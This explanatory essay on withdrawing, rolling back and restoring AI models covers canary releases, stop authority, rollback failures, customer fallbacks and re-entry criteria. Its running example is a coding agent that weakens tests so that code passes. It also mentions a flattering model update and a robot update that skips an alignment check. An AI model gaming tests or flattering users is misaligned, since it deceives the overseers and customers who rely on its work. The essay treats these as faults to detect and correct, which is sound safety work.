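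O'Brien and colleagues propose that the vendor first notify safety-critical customers, such as the makers of a mental health app, and explain what can replace the model. For individual subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough. The vendor can do this only if it already knows which customers are safety-critical. It may also have a reason to delay its response to an intrusion, because security teams sometimes watch intruders quietly to learn who they are and how to keep them out.

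### Who can order a withdrawal?

O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend a particular division of authority, but they describe the main choices. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Who decides | Speed | Commercial pressure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic rule | Seconds | None during the incident, though managers can loosen the rule beforehand | Acts on false alarms and misses what nobody foresaw |
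| An on-call engineer | Minutes | Some, because the engineer may fear blame for a needless outage | May know little about the wider consequences |
| An executive committee | Hours or days | A great deal, because its members answer for revenue | May act too late |

Automatic rules are best for harm that nobody can undo. A filter should block instructions for making a pathogen before a person reviews them, because nobody can take the text back once the user has it.

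For slower harm, the on-call engineer is usually the better choice. Suppose that after two independent alarms, there is a 77% probability that the coding agent is weakening tests. On the earlier figures, leaving it running for a day until a committee can meet would cost an expected $62,000 or so in faulty code, while a day without the agent costs $24,000. The engineer should stop it, and the committee can meet afterwards to decide matters that need its authority, such as compensating customers or keeping the agent off for a month.

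An engineer with the authority to pull a model will hesitate to do so if a false alarm could damage their career. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends reviews that don't assign blame, because people close to an incident then disclose more. It also recommends regular drills so that staff remember the procedure. Preparation seems to help in practice. O'Brien and colleagues cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said preparation had reduced red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot.

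Contracts can put pressure on whoever decides about a withdrawal. If a vendor has promised customers 99.9% uptime, it may owe them more refunds for every extra hour the model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues propose adding emergency exceptions to such contracts. They also suggest that AI companies could pool the losses from withdrawals, as shipowners do with some of their liabilities, with rules to stop careless members from shifting their losses onto careful ones.

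### Canary releases and staged rollouts

A new version is easiest to withdraw when few people have received it. In a canary release, the operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version and watches the results. A staged rollout then increases the share in steps, perhaps to 10%, 50% and 100%. The old version still runs for everyone else, so the operator can reverse the change by redirecting requests to it. Few customers have had time to adapt to the new version, and little data depends on it. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, by contrast, came after a full release and took about 24 hours.

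Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and a new version gives a seriously wrong answer in one of every 200. A 1% canary would produce 50 such answers a day, which is enough to notice, while a full release would produce 5,000. But if the fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, it will appear in the canary about once every ten days, and an operator who expands the release after two days will probably miss it.

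*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) argues that a canary release needs a stop condition set in advance and someone with the authority to stop it. The operator can also limit the tools, data and money available to the new version. An agent that rewrites its own prompts or memory must not do so during the trial, because the operator would then be observing a different version from the one that passed the tests.

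A canary also has to measure the right things. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical update that makes a robot grip 40% harder and skip an alignment check. The robot works faster and succeeds more often, so the update would pass a canary that tracks speed and errors. But abnormal events rise from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for restoring the old version relies on the skipped check. OpenAI's flattering update did well in its A/B test for a similar reason.

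Another option is shadow deployment, in which the new version receives the same live inputs as the old one but can't act on them. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, isolated tests caught 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and shadow deployment caught the other 40%. With the full set of checks, robots completed 67.4% of tasks at the end, compared with 72.9% when every update went live immediately, although that gap could be due to chance. But by the last round, 60% of the immediate activations were unsafe, compared with none of the checked ones.

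### Why a rollback can fail

Going back to an earlier version sounds like undoing an edit, but the rest of the system may have changed since.

An update may change the format of stored data. Suppose the new coding agent structures its project notes differently. After two weeks, the old agent can't read the notes of any of the 300 engineers. Lonkar would prepare a recovery package before the update, with the old configuration, the versions of all tools and interfaces, and either a snapshot of the agent's memory or a way to convert the memory back to the old format. A snapshot is simpler, but restoring it loses everything the agent has stored since.

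The old version also needs machines to run on. The operator may be using the old version's chips to run the new one, or may have replaced them with a type that the old software doesn't support. Keeping enough spare machines to run a large model for every customer is expensive, so an operator might keep only enough for its most important customers and make the rest wait.

Customers also rewrite their prompts to suit the new version, and those prompts may work badly or not at all on the old one. If the new version accepts longer documents, a law firm may start sending it 300-page contracts that the old version can't process.

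Rollback is hardest when an agent is in the middle of a task, because it changes the software but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the operator cuts off an agent that has paid 40 of 100 invoices, a fallback that starts from the top of the list will pay those 40 again. The operator needs a record, kept outside the agent, of which payments went through.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) goes beyond allowing or denying an agent's action and offers six ways to interrupt the agent: pause it, ask a person, reduce its permissions, change the action, postpone the action until some condition holds, or reverse it. Reducing permissions could let the invoice agent finish its records while preventing further payments. Tallam has tested the core software but has not tested the whole design with a working agent.

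Some actions can't be reversed. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, but once a customer has read a confidential email, it can't undo the disclosure. Lonkar recommends using compensating actions where they exist, and identifying the irreversible actions before the agent gets permission to take them. The company could then require a person to approve each irreversible action.

### The rollback experiments

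Qin and colleagues also measured how often rollback works, using a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate software module with numbered versions. They activated an upgraded module and then introduced drift through noisy sensors, a change in the distribution of objects, delayed motors, or all three. A rollback counted as successful if it restored a safe, working state.

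They made 12 attempts for each of the four kinds of drift in each of five randomised runs, 240 in all, and 79.6% succeeded. The success rate was 78.3% for sensor noise and for the combination, 80.0% for the change in objects, and 81.7% for motor delay. With 60 attempts of each kind, the best and worst results differ by only two successes, so the experiment doesn't show that any kind of drift is harder to recover from than another.

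Before activating a new version, their system checks that it can still reload the old one, that the fallbacks still work, and that the monitor would detect the new version's failures. The researchers estimate that rollback success would fall to 58.3% without this check. This estimate is less reliable than the 79.6% because they calculated it from records of the full system and didn't run the system without the check.

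About one rollback in five failed in these experiments, even though the system was built for rollback and the conditions were fairly easy. That is a good reason to rehearse, but these numbers can't be used to predict how often an AI company's rollback would work. The simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real robot might be holding something heavy over a person. A chat service doesn't have to move a robot arm to safety, but it may hold stored data from millions of users.

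### The customer's side

A business that rents a model can't control when the vendor withdraws it. UK regulators already require financial firms to plan for similar losses. The firms must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service can bear.

Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a tolerance measured only in hours of outage will miss the most typical failure of AI. If a lender moves into a new market, its model may make steadily worse decisions while still scoring every application on time. The service never goes down, so it stays within the tolerance. Shelby proposes that firms also set a tolerance for wrong answers and decide in advance when to treat a model that is running badly as one that has stopped.

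For a hypothetical bank's customer service assistant, the two tolerances might be four hours offline and a 2% error rate in a weekly sample of answers about fees and payments. If errors reach 3%, the bank moves customers to its call centre, as it would in an outage. Shelby acknowledges that errors are harder to detect when a firm uses the model through a vendor's interface and the model may change without notice.

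The call centre has to be able to take over the assistant's work when the bank withdraws it. Suppose customers ask 12,000 questions a day and the assistant answers 9,000. The bank has cut the call centre to 50 people, who can each answer 60 questions a day, so without the assistant they can answer only a quarter of the total. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional", because it exists in a document but nobody has kept the staff or skills it needs. The bank could rehire people, train staff in other departments to help, or plan to answer only urgent questions, such as reports of stolen cards. It should also occasionally switch the assistant off for a morning and measure how long customers wait.

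A second AI model is often a cheaper fallback than people. Shelby recommends that a firm connect to models through its own interface, so that it can change vendors without rebuilding its software. The firm still has to test its prompts on the second model, and it can check that they keep working by sending that model 5% of ordinary traffic. A fallback from the same vendor is easier to set up but may become unavailable at the same time as the first model. Anthropic's other models stayed available when it suspended Fable 5, but a failure in a vendor's data centres could take all of its models offline.

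### Re-entry criteria

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model shown to be capable of causing a catastrophe, with outside testers involved if possible. They left the specific requirements to later research. For less extreme faults, a reasonable set of requirements has four parts, which the payments company could apply to an agent it withdrew for weakening tests.

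Before the company concludes that it has found the cause, engineers should be able to reproduce the fault in the withdrawn version and remove it by changing one thing. If they can't, the agent might still return with fewer permissions. For example, it could be allowed to propose code but not edit tests.

**The fix has passed a test on fresh tasks.** Lonkar points out that once developers use a test result to improve a version, the same tasks no longer give independent evidence about it. The company should therefore finalise the repaired agent before drawing new tasks for the test. It should also check that the repair hasn't made the agent worse at its other work by more than a limit set in advance.

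The missed failure also has to go into the envelope. *SoK* recommends turning each incident into permanent tests. The payments company could add tasks in which weakening a test is the easiest way to make the code pass. It should run the new tests on the withdrawn version first, because if that version passes, they can't detect the fault.

The model returns gradually. Ten engineers might use the agent for a week, then 50, then all 300, with a stricter withdrawal trigger than usual and the fallback still running.

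The people who repair a model should not also approve its return. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this separation worked in COVID-19 vaccine trials, several of which paused when a participant fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial. Restarting was slow and much harder than pausing, because the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

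### Why returning needs stronger evidence than staying

The coding agent may stay in service if it weakens tests in at most three of 300 sampled changes. Passing this check is weak evidence of a low rate, since an agent that weakens tests in 2.5% of all its changes would still pass about 6% of the time. To return the agent to service after a withdrawal, the company could require 300 sampled changes with no weakened tests. An agent with a true rate of 1% would then pass only 4.9% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time.

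The stricter standard makes sense because an agent is more likely to have a problem after a confirmed fault than in an ordinary week. In an ordinary week, the chance of a real violation was 1%, and a clean check reduced it to about 0.1%. After a confirmed fault, the main question is whether the repair worked, and repairs often fail. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in June 2026 and were entering closed lanes again by October. If the chance that a repair has failed is 30% (an invented figure), the same clean check reduces it only to 4.3%. A second independent clean check reduces it to 0.5%, and a third reduces it to below 0.1%.

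Waiting also costs less once everyone has moved to the fallback. Suppose the move costs the payments company $50,000 in lost work, and the older agent is worth $30,000 a week less than the new one. Withdrawing the new agent for a week then costs $80,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of $400,000 in damage is above 20%. Once the engineers have moved, another week costs only $30,000, so the agent should stay out unless the chance is below 7.5%. One clean check would be enough to show that. If the possible damage were $4 million, the threshold would be 0.75% and the company would need two clean checks.

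A team under pressure may keep adjusting the agent and resubmitting it until it passes by luck. A faulty agent with a 5% chance of passing each test has a 14% chance of getting through in three attempts. Lonkar proposes making each test stricter than the last, so that a faulty agent's total chance of passing stays below 5% however many times the team tries. In this example, the agent would need 348 clean changes on the first attempt, 486 on the second and 567 on the third.

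The stricter standard shouldn't apply when the investigation shows the alarm was false. If a new version of the grader misread a harmless test format, the agent is no more likely to be faulty than before. The company should correct the grader, rescore the same changes, and restore the agent the same day.
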